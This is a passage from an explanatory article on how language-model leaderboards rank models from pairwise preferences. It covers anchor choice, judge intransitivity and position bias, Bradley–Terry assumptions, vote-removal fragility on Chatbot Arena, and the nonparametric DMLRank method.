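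Some of these changes may be swaps between models of nearly equal quality. With 805 instructions, a win rate near one half has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. Xu and colleagues don't separate this noise from the effect of the anchor.

They attribute the instability to the judge's inconsistent preferences. On single instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among three models' responses were intransitive in 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of cases, most often when the three models were of similar quality. For the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23 per cent regardless of the models' quality, close to the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce.

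Position bias accounts for part of this. Xu and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders and checked whether the verdict changed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the order changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96 per cent of instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo this happened much less often, and intransitive preferences were more common on the affected instructions. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's intransitivity by 17 to 44 per cent, compared with choosing one order at random. Some intransitive preferences remained on instructions where the order made no difference, so position bias isn't the only cause. Prompting the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but made intransitive preferences more common.

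The win rates averaged over all instructions contained no cycles, but they violated the Bradley–Terry model in milder ways. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. Under the model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent. Averaging over instructions can produce a gap like this even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

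It can also make the ranking depend on the anchor. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model on each of two equally common prompts. Model X scores 2 on both, while model Y scores 6 on the first and 0 on the second. Against a weak anchor that scores 0 on both, X wins 88 per cent of the time and Y wins 75 per cent. Against a strong anchor that scores 4 on both, X wins 12 per cent and Y wins 45 per cent. A better judge wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because a model does well against the weak anchor by avoiding bad responses and against the strong one by giving some excellent responses.

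Some anchors are also less informative than others. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. With OpenAI's o3 as the anchor, the ranking agreed poorly with the human ranking, even with more samples. If an anchor beats nearly every model, the win rates bunch together near zero. Two models that trail it by 4 and 5 score units would win 1.8 and 0.7 per cent of comparisons, a difference of about two standard errors on 805 prompts. If the anchor were level with the better of the two, they would win 50 and 27 per cent, a difference of nearly ten standard errors. An anchor that loses to nearly every model would cause the same problem, with win rates bunched near 100 per cent.

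### Replacing the anchor with a tournament

Xu and colleagues propose comparing every pair of models instead of comparing each model with a fixed baseline. A Bradley–Terry fit then converts the results into ratings. They checked this ranking and AlpacaEval's against Chatbot Arena's for the same 20 models.

| Ranking | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in a different order from Arena's (of 190) |
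|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Tournament | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval with length control | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Tournament with length control | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The last column is calculated from the Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The tournament corrects four or five pairs, while length control corrects 17 or 18. But Xu and colleagues used a version of Arena's ranking that itself adjusts for length and style, which favored length control. With 20 models, a difference of four pairs is weak evidence for the tournament.

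In a full tournament, adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 also requires 20 new match-ups instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduce this to about five by choosing each opponent according to the results so far, much like a binary search. The resulting rankings agree with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from a full tournament.

In a tournament, a model's rank depends on the whole pool rather than on one anchor. If every pairing has equal weight, the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues applies to models as well as responses, and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks models by their average win rate against the rest of the pool. In a pool of X, Y and the weak and strong anchors, Y averages 58 per cent and X 48 per cent. If developers enter three more copies of the weak anchor, X's average rises to 68 per cent and Y's to 67, so X now ranks above Y although nobody's preferences have changed.

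Arena states that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however often it shows each model. Reweighting can remove the effect of how often two models are compared, but if the Bradley–Terry model is false, the scores still depend on which models are on the leaderboard.

### Two votes that decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would need to remove from a leaderboard to change the top-ranked model. Trying every subset would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refit the scores exactly. The refit confirms any ranking change they report, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

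| Dataset | Judge | Votes or matches removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
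| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 Turbo from second place to first, ahead of another version. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In both of the two votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry fit, just as wrongly ordered pairs do in reward-model training. A loss that had a 10 per cent chance contributes nine times as much to the gradient as a win that had a 90 per cent chance.

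These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The finding mostly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which a confidence interval can also show. But Huang and colleagues found that removing a small share of votes could also change rankings based on confidence intervals, so that a sole leader then shared first place. The basketball result suggests that the fragility comes from close contests rather than from something specific to language models.

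Changing the top ranking on MT-bench required removing by far the largest share of data among the language model benchmarks. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators may explain this. MT-bench also has only six models, which makes a near tie for first place less likely. Neither human nor language model judges produced consistently more robust rankings.

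### Ranking without the Bradley–Terry assumption

AlpacaEval doesn't need a model of preferences because its judge compares every response with the anchor model's. On Chatbot Arena, each prompt receives a vote on only one pair of models. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) proposes DMLRank, a method that ranks models from such votes without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

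The user first chooses what the ranking should measure, as a function of the preference probabilities on each prompt. One choice is the Borda score. Another is rank centrality, which scores each model by the share of time a hypothetical rater would spend on it if they kept switching between models, favouring those more likely to win. The third takes the Bradley–Terry scores whose gaps are closest to the log-odds on each prompt and averages them over prompts.

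The third choice differs from Arena's calculation, which fits one set of scores to votes pooled over all prompts. In the example with two prompts and three models, the first model leads the second by 1.5 units (261 points on Arena's scale) when the scores are averaged, and by 1.18 units (205 points) when the scores are fitted to the pooled votes.

DMLRank then trains an ordinary classifier to predict votes from the prompt and the pair of models, and uses the actual votes to correct its errors. For the win rate of one model against another, the estimate is the average over all prompts of

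q(x) + (S/π(x)) · (Y − q(x)),

where q(x) is the classifier's prediction, S is 1 if the pair received a vote on that prompt and 0 otherwise, Y is the result of the vote, and π(x) is the probability that the pair would receive one. Suppose the classifier predicts 0.6 for every prompt, one prompt in ten received a vote on this pair, and the first model won 70 per cent of those votes. Dividing by 0.1 makes each vote stand for ten prompts, so the correction averages 0.1 and the estimate becomes 0.7. A language model judge can supply extra input to the classifier without its mistakes becoming part of the truth.

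In simulations, Frauen and colleagues compared this estimate with one that used the classifier alone. The classifier's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true scores in 5 to 20 per cent of runs, compared with 85 to 97 per cent for the corrected intervals. Assuming the Bradley–Terry model made the estimate more accurate when the simulated preferences followed that model and less accurate when they didn't. On 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, all three kinds of score gave rankings broadly similar to the published one.

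The method replaces the assumption about preferences with assumptions about how the votes arose. Every pair of models must have some chance of receiving a vote on every kind of prompt, and π(x) must be known or estimated. For a given prompt, whether someone votes must not depend on what the vote would have been. Visitors who vote only when one response is clearly better would violate this. Leaderboards also retire old models, which are then never compared with models added later. A Bradley–Terry fit can estimate the missing comparisons from other results, but DMLRank has no votes on those pairs to check its classifier against.

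### Why new arenas keep the model

Arenas that opened in late 2026 still rely on Bradley–Terry scores, probably because they have few votes for each pair of models. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 12 language models by how well they analyse users' data. It has 2,038 votes for 66 possible pairings, or about 31 per pairing, so a win rate estimated from one pairing alone would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model has only 11 free parameters, and every vote helps to estimate them. *DSArena* also penalises large scores, which steadies the estimates for models with few votes or one-sided records.

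The opponents are uneven too, because each user picks one of the two models. A model that users often pit against weak opponents would have an inflated raw win rate, which the Bradley–Terry fit corrects. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, give the same reason for using it to compare four coding agents by the games they build. They convert the fitted scores back into an expected win rate against an average opponent, which is easier to read than a chess-style rating. The correction can still go wrong when some models have far more comparisons than others. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a test in which the Bradley–Terry model was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was the most consistent.

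The formula is also easy to extend. Sun and colleagues add terms for position and for features of the reports, and find that people favour reports with more figures and tables even after controlling for which model wrote them. Arena says it chose the method because it is well proven, quick to compute and easy to combine with style control. These reasons hold even if the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly true.

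Arena no longer uses pairwise votes to rank agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Instead, it assigns models to sessions at random and measures results such as whether the user marked the task as a success. According to Arena, a model's score is the difference between its average result and the average for a baseline mix of models. Random assignment replaces the Bradley–Terry fit used elsewhere, because no model systematically receives easier tasks and there is no opponent to adjust for.
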